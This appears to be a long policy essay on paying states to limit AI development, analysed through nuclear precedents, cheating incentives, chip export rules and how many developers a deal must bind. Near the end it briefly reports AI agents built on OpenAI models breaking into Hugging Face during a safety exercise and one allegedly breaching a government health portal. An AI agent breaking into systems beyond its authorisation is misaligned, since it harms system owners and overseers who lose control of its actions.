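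To check research more directly, inspectors would need access to the researchers' daily work. Scher lists 28 measures, including auditors based permanently inside companies, monitoring software on employees' computers, review of papers before publication and workplaces without personal phones. Some of these have precedents. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept its own inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. But nuclear plants have far less software that a rival would want to steal, and the commission inspects plants in its own country.

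Scher would prefer to have an AI review a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it had found a possible violation. This could protect secrets in the same way as the missile sensor. Both sides would first have to trust that the AI was competent, that nobody had tampered with it and that the company had shown it all the relevant code. Even then, a government could misuse the monitoring to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would reduce the risk of abuse but could delay the response to a breach.

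Some recipients would need much more intrusive checks than others. A middle power that imports all its advanced chips could accept a simple exchange in which the supplier keeps a list of the chips, inspectors count them, and meters check for large training runs. Its researchers could work largely undisturbed as long as the threshold for a large run stayed high enough. The same checks would leave much more uncertainty in China, which makes some of its own chips and has many experienced AI researchers. To provide similar assurance, China would have to open its chip factories and leading laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the United States would probably have to do the same.

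## Whether both sides keep their promises

A recipient defaults when it resumes the forbidden work, and detecting this helps the offerer only if the recipient then loses something it cares about. The durability premise also depends on the offerer, which defaults when it withholds the benefit from a recipient that has kept to the limit, or when it attacks a state it had promised to leave alone.

### When cheating pays

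Suppose a recipient gets a payment x in every period and could gain another g per period by cheating. The offerer catches a cheat with probability p in each period, and from then on the recipient gets neither x nor g. As in the earlier examples, d is the weight on the next period. An honest recipient's payments are worth x/(1−d) in total. A cheat collects x + g now and, if nobody catches it, is in the same position next period, so cheating is worth (x + g)/(1 − d(1−p)). Honesty pays if

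x ≥ g(1−d)/(d·p)

With g = 10 and d = 0.9, a payment of about 2.2 is enough when p = 0.5, but about 22 is needed when p = 0.05. The payment must also meet the recipient's minimum price. In the earlier example, the offerer could afford only 9 per period, so at p = 0.05 payments alone would not get the recipient to keep its promise.

These figures hold only if the cheating ends once the offerer discovers it. A government might instead continue openly, losing the payments but keeping the gain. The condition then becomes x ≥ g(1−d+d·p)/(d·p), so x must be at least about 12 at p = 0.5 and about 32 at p = 0.05. If the offerer's only penalty is to stop paying, it therefore has to pay more than the cheating is worth.

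The calculation also assumes that a late discovery still hurts the cheat. Suppose cheating brings the recipient nothing until it completes a decisive capability at the end of the fourth period. The offerer has a 94% chance of catching the cheat in time if p = 0.5 (1 − 0.5⁴), but a 19% chance if p = 0.05. After that, the offerer can still stop paying, but the recipient may no longer need the money, or may be able to demand more.

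Better detection deters cheating more than larger payments do here. With payments of 22 and a 5% chance of detection, the recipient would cheat if the finished capability were worth more than about 280 to it. With payments of only 2.2 but a 50% chance of detection, it would cheat only if the capability were worth more than about 450. If leaders believed that a capability would make their country permanently secure, they might value it far above either figure, and the threat of losing payments would not deter them.

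Governments that care more about the future have more to lose by cheating, which should make a deal more likely to last. But Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that a government that expects to live with an agreement for decades also has more reason to hold out for better terms, which may delay the deal.

### When the offerer has a reason to stop

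Spaniel's butter-for-bombs agreements last because an offerer that stops paying can expect the recipient to build weapons, and so loses more than it saves. In the earlier example, it loses 90 and saves 50. The threat is weaker if the recipient has dismantled its plants and would need longer to build. Each extra period lowers the offerer's loss by a tenth, so after six extra periods the loss is about 48, less than the 50 saved, and the offerer would gain by defaulting.

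Thorough dismantling protects the offerer but leaves the recipient vulnerable if the offerer stops paying. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer the bargain to none, but at least one would later have a reason to break it. To reduce the risk, the recipient can dismantle in small steps, with the offerer paying for each one. The offerer can also spend money early that it would waste by breaking the deal.

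### North Korea's reactors

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 used both methods. North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle the reactors and reprocessing plant that could supply plutonium for bombs. Its one working reactor produced enough plutonium for up to one bomb a year, and two larger reactors under construction would have raised the total to about thirty bombs' worth a year. In return, an American-led consortium would build two light-water reactors, the usual type of power reactor, and deliver 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was running.

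*Normalization by Other Means* (Lawrence, 2020) sets out the order of the steps. North Korea froze its plants at the start. The consortium would then build much of the first reactor, leaving out the key nuclear parts. Before those parts arrived, North Korea had to let inspectors into a disputed waste site that might show how much plutonium it had already made. It would send 8,000 spent fuel rods abroad as the parts came in, begin dismantling its own plants when the first new reactor was complete, and finish when the second was.

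The deal ran into trouble almost immediately. Republicans, many of whom opposed it, won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and a shortage of American money delayed the oil deliveries and the reactor construction. Meanwhile, North Korea secretly sought equipment to enrich uranium. The Bush administration confronted North Korea about this in October 2002, then had the consortium stop the oil deliveries and later the construction. North Korea restarted the small reactor, extracted plutonium from the old fuel rods, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

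Scholars disagree about which side broke its promises first. Some think North Korea's secret enrichment shows that it planned to cheat all along. Others reply that the United States had already broken its promises by delivering late. Both have a case, but the breaches differ in kind, because late oil could still arrive, while enrichment gave North Korea a second route to the bomb, one it had renounced in a 1992 declaration with South Korea.

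Lawrence thinks both accounts misunderstand what North Korea wanted. Coal or oil power stations would have been cheaper, quicker to build and easier to connect to its weak grid, but it demanded light-water reactors that it could not fuel or run without foreign help. He concludes that it wanted the reactors less for electricity than to tie the United States into a lasting relationship. Construction accounts for about 70% of the cost of nuclear power, so whoever paid for the reactors would have had a stake in them for decades.

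This would also explain why North Korea argued for so long about whether the reactors would count as American or South Korean. But the Clinton administration knew Congress would not pay for them, so allies, mainly South Korea and Japan, paid instead. By the time the agreement collapsed, the allies had invested nearly $2 billion, and Washington could abandon the project at little cost to itself.

Lawrence convincingly explains the choice of reactor. His evidence about North Korean motives is weaker, since it comes largely from American officials' recollections and the regime's own statements, and prestige might explain some of the same behaviour. The collapse does support his broader point that money already spent restrains only the government that would lose it.

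The freeze did lasting damage to the plutonium programme. The two larger reactors decayed beyond repair, and Lawrence estimates that North Korea gave up more than 98% of its emerging plutonium capacity. But the small reactor still worked, and the fuel rods were still in the country because their removal came later in the schedule. Keeping them protected North Korea against an American default, but also left it able to start making bombs.

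### Ukraine's warheads

Ukraine kept nothing comparable. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic warheads remained on Ukrainian soil, though Moscow held the launch codes. In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Ukraine would send them all to Russia. Russia would supply reactor fuel to compensate Ukraine for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States would help pay for the fuel and for dismantling the missiles. In the first exchange, due within ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads and Russia would provide fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium.

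That December, in the Budapest Memorandum, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The economic part of the bargain largely worked, and the last warheads left Ukraine by June 1996. Russia broke the security promise when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Russian officials have claimed that the memorandum only barred Russia from using nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but its text also rules out other uses of force.

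By then Ukraine had nothing left to withhold. The United States and Britain had promised to consult, and to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but they had not promised to defend it. Russia could veto any action by the Council.

People still disagree about whether Ukraine gave up a usable deterrent. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the weapons because it would need them to deter Russia. Others doubt that Ukraine could have afforded to maintain them, or taken control of them before Russia or the United States intervened. Ukraine had the engineers and factories to build missiles, so it could probably have gained control eventually, but it would have been poor and isolated when it started.

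The deal with Ukraine was the purchase of an existing arsenal, so it was not quite a conditional exchange. It still shows how material benefits differ from security promises. Ukraine could count fuel deliveries as its warheads left, but it could not test a promise about its borders until someone broke it.

### Libya after 2003

Libya announced in December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The following month, American aircraft carried away centrifuge parts, uranium and a bomb design. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. By Baldwin's test, much of what Libya received was the end of a punishment rather than a reward.

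Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's ruler, complained that he had received too little. In late 2009 his government held up the removal of its last highly enriched uranium, about 5 kg in spent research-reactor fuel, but released it within weeks. The amount was small, but Libya had little else left to bargain with.

An uprising against Qaddafi began in February 2011, and his forces attacked the rebels. Both governments that had negotiated the 2003 deal turned against him. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, NATO aircraft bombed his army, and rebels killed him in October.

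Whether this broke the deal depends on what Libya was entitled to expect. The United States and Britain had made no public promise to keep Qaddafi in power, and they said they were responding to his attacks on civilians. Libya had also broken its side of the deal by keeping chemical weapons it never declared, which the government that replaced Qaddafi later found. But other governments focused mainly on what happened to Qaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said in March 2011 that the disarmament deal had been a way to make Libya easy to attack.

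Historians also disagree about why Qaddafi made the deal. Members of the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq, which began as the secret talks were opening. Diplomats who had dealt with Libya earlier pointed out that it had offered to discuss its weapons in 1999, when sanctions were hurting its economy. Both pressures probably mattered. Keeping the programme might not have saved him anyway, since Libya had bought many centrifuge parts but had few working machines, and was probably still years from a bomb.

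### Iran from 2015 to late 2026

Iran's agreement of July 2015 had much more precise terms. For 15 years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kg of it. It would remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and disable the core of an unfinished reactor that could have made plutonium. American officials estimated that breakout time would rise from two or three months to about a year. Iran acted first, shipping about 11 tons of enriched uranium to Russia, and sanctions relief followed in January 2016 once the IAEA confirmed its steps.

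In the Iran nuclear deal, the side offering economic benefits was the first to abandon the central bargain. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and began to restore sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the main limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then exceeded them in stages, and was enriching uranium to 60% by April 2021.

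Defenders of the withdrawal argue that the limits would have expired, that the deal did not restrict Iran's missiles, and that Iran had lied about its earlier weapons work. These are objections to the deal's terms, which Washington had accepted in 2015. Iranian officials and some analysts think the United States had already fallen short of its commitments, because its remaining sanctions deterred banks and investors. The withdrawal was foreseeable, since the agreement was not a treaty and 47 Republican senators had warned Iran in an open letter that the next president could revoke it.

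Both sides could undo at least part of what they had done. The United States restored the sanctions within six months. Iran could return to enrichment because it had kept its centrifuges in storage and its scientists at work, but it could not easily restore the reactor core, which it had filled with concrete.

The position in late 2026 was much worse than before the agreement. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Before the attacks, the IAEA had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs. *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Gulf News, 2026) reported that inspectors had not been able to verify the uranium's location or condition since the attacks, and that there was no verified evidence that Iran had used the gap to move towards a bomb. *The Nuclear Blind Spot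 Growing Inside Iran* (Outlook India, 2026) reported that Iran had let inspectors into the Bushehr power station and said it remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

After an interim deal in June 2026 meant to end a wider war, a new dispute arose over who goes first. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports that the IAEA's head expected inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, while Tehran said visits would have to wait for a final agreement. In November an Iranian deputy foreign minister suggested that the purpose of inspecting the bombed sites might be to judge how well American weapons had worked. Coe and Vaynman describe the same fear, that inspections help an enemy plan its next attack.

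That month Al Arabiya, citing unnamed sources, reported that the proposed terms included a 3.67% cap on uranium enrichment, the same as in the 2015 deal, and the release of $6–9 billion in Iranian assets. The Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed the report in *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026). By 21 November the talks had stalled. The United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment.

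Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, made a similar complaint about Washington. According to Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’* (2026), he said that fighting had resumed 15 days after the June ceasefire, and asked what use an agreement was if war followed two months later. He had an interest in blaming the other side, but a government that has been through the US withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018 and two rounds of attacks will reasonably ask for more in advance. The United States, which can no longer locate Iran's uranium, will also want more in advance.

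### Why deals come when they do

Iran also fits part of a theory about when deals to stop a nuclear programme are made. In *Give Peace a (Second) Chance*, Bas and Coe (2018) argue that these deals tend to come early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when others think it is close to success. Sanctions can enforce an early deal, but a late one needs the threat of immediate attack and has to offer the recipient more. A state that expects a generous late offer will therefore refuse an early one and keep building.

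The European talks with Iran failed when its programme was young, and the 2015 deal came when its breakout time was down to a few months. But Volpe considers the 2015 deal's rewards fairly modest, whereas Bas and Coe would expect a late deal to be more generous. Volpe's "sweet spot" for bargaining, when a state first becomes able to make fissile material, is also hard to place on Bas and Coe's scale. North Korea's programme in 1994 could count as young, since the country had little plutonium, or as nearly finished.

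Bas and Coe also think a deal is possible only if costly conflict would occur without it. This conflicts with Spaniel's view, which is that payments should be expected where the rival cannot credibly threaten war. North Korea in 1994 fits both theories, because President Clinton considered air strikes but feared the war they might cause. If Bas and Coe are right, economic benefits alone would rarely persuade a government to limit AI, because whoever offered them would also need something to threaten it with.

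Their reasoning about late deals matches the four-period calculation above. Near the end of a programme, stopping payments is too slow to deter anyone, so the offerer has to threaten something faster and harsher. For AI, that threat might be an attack on data centres, based on evidence that inspectors could have misread. An early offer would avoid the need for such a threat, but only if governments did not expect a better offer later.

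Better monitoring does not always help either. Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models a state that monitors a rival's programme imperfectly and waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. They find that improving the state's monitoring, or slowing the rival's programme, can encourage proliferation. One plausible reason is that a state that expects to see the last steps can wait to attack, which makes it safer for the rival to start. In the honesty condition, by contrast, a higher p always helps, because the offerer punishes any cheating it finds.

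Political change can also make a deal possible. Vaynman (2026) collected data on about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, and argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that they are more likely when a new leader or public unrest makes a government's intentions harder to predict. Officials who are 90% sure that a rival would cheat will not sign anything, but if a change of leadership brings that estimate closer to 50%, a deal with intrusive monitoring may be worth the risk. Governments that had trusted each other informally may respond to the same uncertainty with a written agreement and light monitoring.

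Her opening example is a meeting in a Miami hotel in September 1987, where President Reagan's advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate on missiles. Soviet advisers had been studying Reagan's political troubles. The two governments signed the treaty that December.

Iran's temporary deal in 2013 also fits the theory, since it came a few months after Iran elected a new president. But the theory is mainly about how agreements begin, and political change has ended them too. The Agreed Framework lost support when control of Congress changed, and the later Iran deal did not survive a change of American president. A recipient that makes a deal with a new American administration therefore has to consider what the next one will do.

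### How quickly each side could reverse an AI deal

In an AI exchange, the offerer could cut off remote access within hours and cancel the next instalment of money, but chips already delivered would lose their value slowly. For example, a recipient that gets 10,000 chips a year, each useful for five years, would build up a stock of 50,000 useful chips. If deliveries then stopped, it would still have 40,000 a year later and 20,000 after three years.

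Slow withdrawal matters less if the danger also develops slowly. If the recipient keeps the full benefit for three periods after the offerer catches it, the payment needed at p = 0.5 rises only from 2.2 to about 3.0. But a recipient could use a data centre with 10,000 chips to break a limit on training within days, long before the chips wore out. Losing access to chips is therefore a poor penalty for breaking such a limit, though it would still hurt a recipient that wanted to keep up for many years.

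If a recipient still had its chips, code and staff, it could restart a halted AI programme almost as quickly as a provider could cut off access. Restarting might even take fewer chips after a halt, because researchers elsewhere could go on publishing more efficient methods, whereas North Korea's unfinished reactors decayed while work on them was stopped.

The recipient's ability to restart gives the offerer a reason to keep paying, since the recipient can respond to a default at once. But it also means the offerer would have little warning if the recipient defaulted. If the offerer kept developing its own AI, after three years it might be so far ahead that it no longer feared anything the recipient could build. The threat of a restart would then give it little reason to keep paying.

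The parties could make restarting harder by destroying chips or moving them to another country. Deleting model weights would be less reassuring, because nobody could prove that no copy remained. An irreversible step would put the recipient in Ukraine's position unless the offerer did something equally hard to undo.

By Lawrence's reasoning, the offerer should put its own money into something it would lose by leaving, such as data centres in the recipient's country. The Gulf chip deals mostly work the other way, with the recipients investing in the United States. Remote access commits the offerer even less, because it is the easiest benefit to cut off after a breach and therefore also in an unrelated quarrel.

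Placing money with a third party solves only part of the problem, because the side that released it may still be able to block access to it. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, the United States let $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue move from South Korea to restricted accounts in Qatar for humanitarian purchases. After Hamas attacked Israel the following month, American officials said that they and Qatar had agreed to block access to the money.

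### American chip rules since January 2025

American chip policy offers some evidence about how far a recipient could rely on a promise of AI benefits. The main changes were these:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts countries into tiers for chip exports |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China |
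| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | It agrees to license the H20 after all |
| September 2025 | It extends export restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies |
| November 2025 | It suspends that extension for a year as part of a trade truce with China |
| January 2026 | It allows sales of the more powerful H200 to China |
| May 2026 | It states that Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries need licences for advanced chips |
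| July 2026 | It eases the rules for the United Arab Emirates |
| November 2026 | It restricts chip sales to foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers |

That makes ten changes in less than two years, while a data centre may take years to build and pay for itself. Even the current rule was sometimes unclear. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) said the May statement closed a gap of about 18 months that may have let Chinese firms buy advanced chips abroad without licences, but some Trump officials disputed that the gap ever existed.

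The November rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security matters most for remote access. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies from China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of full speed, that many chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days.

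Operators already above that level have 90 days to get a licence, or they may face export restrictions. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the bureau will decide case by case, using criteria it has not explained, and has not said what happens to an operator still waiting for a decision when the 90 days end. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also came under a general licence requirement, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting rules.

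The Commerce Department said it acted to stop Chinese companies from avoiding existing controls by renting chips in other countries, as quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). This purpose is legitimate, and any working exchange would need a similar way to close gaps. But the data-centre owners who must now seek licences may have broken no rule when they signed their contracts.

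Different parts of the government also seem to have wanted different things. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people, that the head of the same bureau had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The bureau said the November rule was the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

None of these changes broke a conditional exchange, because no foreign government had agreed to limit its AI development in return for the chips. The Emirates, which did accept security conditions, have been treated better over time. The November rule kept the favourable treatment they gained in July, including a presumption that the United States will approve most of their licence applications. This suggests that the United States can reward a cooperative partner, though the two countries have not yet had a serious dispute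 or a change of US president since the arrangement began.

An offerer has to pay more to keep a recipient honest if the recipient doubts that the payments will continue. Suppose there is a 20% chance each period that Washington cancels the arrangement for its own reasons, and that a cancelled arrangement is worth nothing to the recipient, whether or not it cheated. The weight on the next period then falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the payment needed at p = 0.5 more than triples, from 2.2 to 7.8.

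Congress could reduce this risk by writing the benefit into law and funding it for several years, which it did not do for North Korea. Such a law would be harder to reverse than a Commerce Department rule, but also much harder to pass. Without one, a careful recipient would keep its chips and engineers together until it had received the benefits for some years, and the country offering them would have to accept that the programme it was paying to stop could restart within days.

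## How many states and firms must be bound

Under the coverage premise, an exchange has to bind enough holders of a technology that outsiders cannot undo the result. A recipient could keep its promise for decades and still change little if others built what it had given up. Only the United States had nuclear weapons in 1945, and the Soviet Union had them from 1949, so for a few years an agreement between the two governments would have covered every holder. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. For AI, the number of holders depends heavily on what counts as holding the technology.

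### Who holds frontier AI

The smallest group is the developers able to train a frontier model, though there is no agreed limit on how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count. A reasonable list for late 2026 has roughly ten firms in two states, with five in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and about as many in China, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. A few firms elsewhere, such as France's Mistral, are trying to catch up.

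If a powerful model is closed, the developer, the cloud companies that host it, and any spies who have stolen it have copies of its weights. If the model is open, everyone who has downloaded it has a copy, and nobody can count how many people that is.

The third group has enough chips to run or adapt a model. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 consists of 671 billion numbers, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a single server with eight of them can hold the whole model. The draft superintelligence agreement would not require registration of a server this small. Epoch AI estimates that 3.36 million chips have small or unknown owners. These would fill about 420,000 servers of this size, though many of the chips are probably less capable or in use for other work.

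| Kind of holder | Firms | States | Can an exchange still bind them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to train a frontier model | About ten | Two | Yes |
| Has the weights of a leading closed model | The developers and a few cloud companies | Mainly the United States and China | Yes, unless someone steals a copy |
| Has the weights of an open model | Unknown | Most countries | No |
| Has enough chips to run a large open model | Possibly many thousands | Most countries | Partly, through future chip supplies |

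An offerer that wants to slow the training of new models is therefore in a situation more like that of 1949 than today's nuclear world. If it wants to control models that already exist, it faces far more holders than any nuclear agreement has covered.

### Why a published model cannot be bought back

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier it had estimated a gap of about a year. The newer figure is based on benchmark scores, which can overstate the abilities of a model whose developer trained it with those benchmarks in mind. The field also changes quickly, so the gap may be different in late 2026.

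Even if open models were a year behind the frontier, an offerer would have little time. If the leading firms agreed to stop where they were but the developers of open models did not, the open models would catch up, and anyone could then download a model as capable as those of the leading firms. A limit on frontier training therefore also has to cover firms somewhat behind the frontier, at least those that publish their weights. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so China's participation matters even if American firms are ahead.

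Paying for restraint does not work once a model has been published for download. Ukraine gave up each warhead it shipped to Russia, but someone who sells a copy of a model can keep another. Whoever offered the money would not know whom to pay, and the offer would give people who had never downloaded the model a reason to do so. Paying the developer to remove the official download page would slow new users slightly but do nothing about existing copies.

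An offer should come before a developer publishes a model, when there may be only one party to persuade. The developer gives up less by withholding the model if it can still sell remote access to it. But a firm that publishes its models to win customers from a rival that keeps its own closed, or a government that encourages this to reduce dependence on American companies, would want more in return.

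### The price of each further recipient

The cost of an exchange rises with the number of recipients, but the benefit to the offerer may not. In the earlier worked example, a recipient would hold back for 5 per period, and the offerer would pay up to 9 to prevent it from building. If a second recipient posed a separate danger of the same size, it would be worth paying both. But if both could build the same dangerous system, and the harm would be the same whichever of them built it, paying both would cost 10 to prevent a harm worth 9. Paying only one would not prevent the harm, because the other would still build the system.

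Holders can also gain by waiting. Suppose the offerer would pay up to 90 per period if ten holders all held back, and nothing if any of them refused. Each would accept 5, so the arrangement could cost 50. After nine have signed, the offerer is paying 45 and would still gain by paying the tenth anything below 45, so the last holder can ask for almost nine times what the others received. Since each holder can work this out, each would prefer to sign last, and the arrangement may never start.

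India's experience shows that a country can gain by holding out. It stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group nevertheless exempted it from the rule requiring safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. India accepted inspections at its civilian reactors and gained access to foreign fuel and technology, while keeping its weapons. Some inspection was arguably better than none, but countries that had given up nuclear weapons in return for similar access had reason to feel they had settled too early.

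Recipients also compare terms. Gheorghe (2019) recounts in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that the United Arab Emirates announced in 2015 that it no longer felt bound by its promise to make no nuclear fuel. That year's nuclear deal had let Iran keep enriching uranium. A generous offer to a holder of the technology that is hard to persuade can therefore lead those who have already agreed to demand more.

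An offerer can reduce this problem by offering everyone the same terms and starting once enough holders have joined, though it then has to tolerate some outsiders. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force after its three depositary governments and 40 other states had ratified it, so no single state outside those three could demand better terms for letting it begin. The offerer can also penalize waiting, as Belfield's proposal to deny chips to non-members would. American policy has sometimes rewarded waiting instead. In November 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, President Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. A government that expects to get those chips anyway has little reason to accept a limit in exchange for them now.

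### The chance that everyone complies

Suppose each holder has a 95% chance of keeping the limit over some period, such as ten years, independently of the others. With n holders, the chance that all of them comply is 0.95^n. The table shows this chance, along with the chances that at most one or at most two holders break the limit.

| Holders | All comply | At most one breaks the limit | At most two break it |
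|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.998 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

Getting the same 90% assurance from twenty holders as from two would require each of the twenty to be about 99.5% reliable, and no method of checking AI comes close to guaranteeing that.

The holders' decisions would probably not be independent. If those decisions all depended mainly on relations between Washington and Beijing, most holders would comply or break the limit together, and the chance of full compliance among twenty could stay near 95%. One breach can also lead to others. Gheorghe quotes Saudi Arabia's crown prince saying that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". Such imitation makes the first breach much more harmful, though not more likely.

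The number of breaches an agreement can survive depends on the danger it addresses. The nuclear regime has survived four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty, partly because their acquiring the bomb did not give it to everyone else. If the main fear is that a rival will gain a military advantage, an AI agreement might also survive a breach, since other states could respond. But if the fear is that a model will escape human control, or that model weights will end up on the internet and help someone make a pathogen, a single breach could cause the harm the agreement was meant to prevent.

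### The case for binding a few suppliers

A chip-based agreement would not need to bind everyone who might want to train a frontier model, because large training runs need advanced chips, which depend on a few companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Binding the governments that regulate these companies, along with China, which controls the main rival supply chain, might cover most frontier training.

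A supply chain can also improve the offerer's odds of keeping chips from outsiders. Suppose making a chip takes three stages, one company controls each, and each company independently keeps to its export limits with probability 0.95. An outsider gets new chips only if all three companies break their limits, which has a chance of about one in 8,000. One company that keeps to its limits is therefore enough to protect the agreement, whereas with twenty holders one weak member could undo it. If three competitors share a stage, the outsider needs only one of them to sell, and the chance that at least one will is about 14%.

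The real figure would be much worse than one in 8,000, since a single smuggler or change in American policy could defeat several stages at once. The argument also covers only new chips, not chips already in private hands or weights already published, and it becomes weaker as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous training run needs. But it shows that counting potential users exaggerates the difficulty. For several years at least, an agreement on new frontier training could work with two principal governments and a handful of suppliers.

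The nuclear market offers a precedent for paying suppliers. In the early 1970s South Korea wanted a reprocessing plant from France. According to Gheorghe, the United States first tried to offer Seoul a multinational reprocessing centre instead, but realised that this would help Seoul play one supplier off against another. It then focused on the suppliers. France agreed to withdraw its offer if someone compensated it, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. The United States also threatened to stop financing the reactors it had already sold. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

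### How rival suppliers weaken conditions

Gheorghe compiled a history of nuclear trade from 1939 to 2014, covering the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. She argues that competing suppliers lower their prices, improve their products and relax their conditions, because a buyer who dislikes inspections can go elsewhere. In her account, only great powers can stop this, by forcing suppliers into a cartel with common rules. This is hardest when there are several great powers and their rivalry is intense.

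India exploited this competition skilfully. In 1955, while the United States was arranging to build a reactor near Bombay, the head of India's atomic programme accepted an invitation to Moscow, and Indian officials kept the Americans unsure of what the Soviet Union had offered. India also encouraged France, Britain and Canada to compete with one another. It refused to put its imported facilities under international safeguards and accepted looser arrangements with individual suppliers.

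Romania had a similar choice in 1967. The Soviet Union offered it a power reactor on the condition that Romania use Soviet fuel and return it after use, which would have denied Romania the plutonium. Romania looked for better terms in the West. A Canadian official who saw Canada's offer asked, "Are we that desperate?!" Canada won the contract, for reactors that produce more plutonium than the Soviet type. In 1978 Romania bought equipment for handling spent fuel from a French company, which charged less than an American competitor and asked for less intrusive inspections. Romanian scientists used the equipment to extract plutonium in 1985.

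Suppliers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975 and agreed to withhold enrichment and reprocessing plants, though they kept competing to sell reactors. By Gheorghe's count, seven states acquired the bomb by 1974, two more did so by 1990, and only North Korea has done so since. South Africa later gave up its bombs. North Korea and Iran got their enrichment technology from Pakistan, which was outside the group.

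This timing fits her theory, but ten nuclear states are a small sample, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect during the same decade. She also expected proliferation to rise sharply as American dominance faded after 2014, but there are still nine nuclear states. The superpowers kept cooperating in the suppliers' group through the tense early 1980s, when one might expect trouble given her emphasis on rivalry.

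### Joint enforcement by the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, offer a different account of why such rivals cooperated. Early proliferation had disrupted relations inside each superpower's alliance, so both wanted to prevent more. In their theory, non-proliferation spreads widely only if the superpowers work together to coerce states that refuse. The superpowers can manage this coercion only if most states comply voluntarily, as part of a bargain.

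A hypothetical example shows why both parts matter. Suppose 60 states could build a bomb, coercing each one costs the superpowers 10 per period, and they will spend at most 50. They can coerce five states, so the bargain has to satisfy the other 55. If one superpower protects the states that the other is trying to coerce, the 50 is wasted, and some of the 55 may ask why they should comply.

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on data about how the superpowers reacted to states that did not join or comply with the treaty, and found support for it. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had doubted. Gheorghe agrees with them that the two strongest powers have to act together, but disagrees about what makes that possible. If Gheorghe is right, the United States and China may have to become less hostile first. If Coe and Vaynman are right, two hostile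 governments could still cooperate once AI controlled by others had caused enough trouble for both.

AI may already be causing trouble of that kind. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and reports that Australia later accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health portal. But the nuclear precedent was mainly about weapons spreading to third countries, while these agents came from an American company, so Beijing may see such incidents as evidence of American carelessness before it sees them as a shared problem.

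### American and Chinese offers to other countries

The two powers are now competing to supply those third countries. The United States has its chip deals and AI Exports Program, and China has created the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, a year after China proposed the organization. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, lists Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia among the founders in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) adds Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African members.

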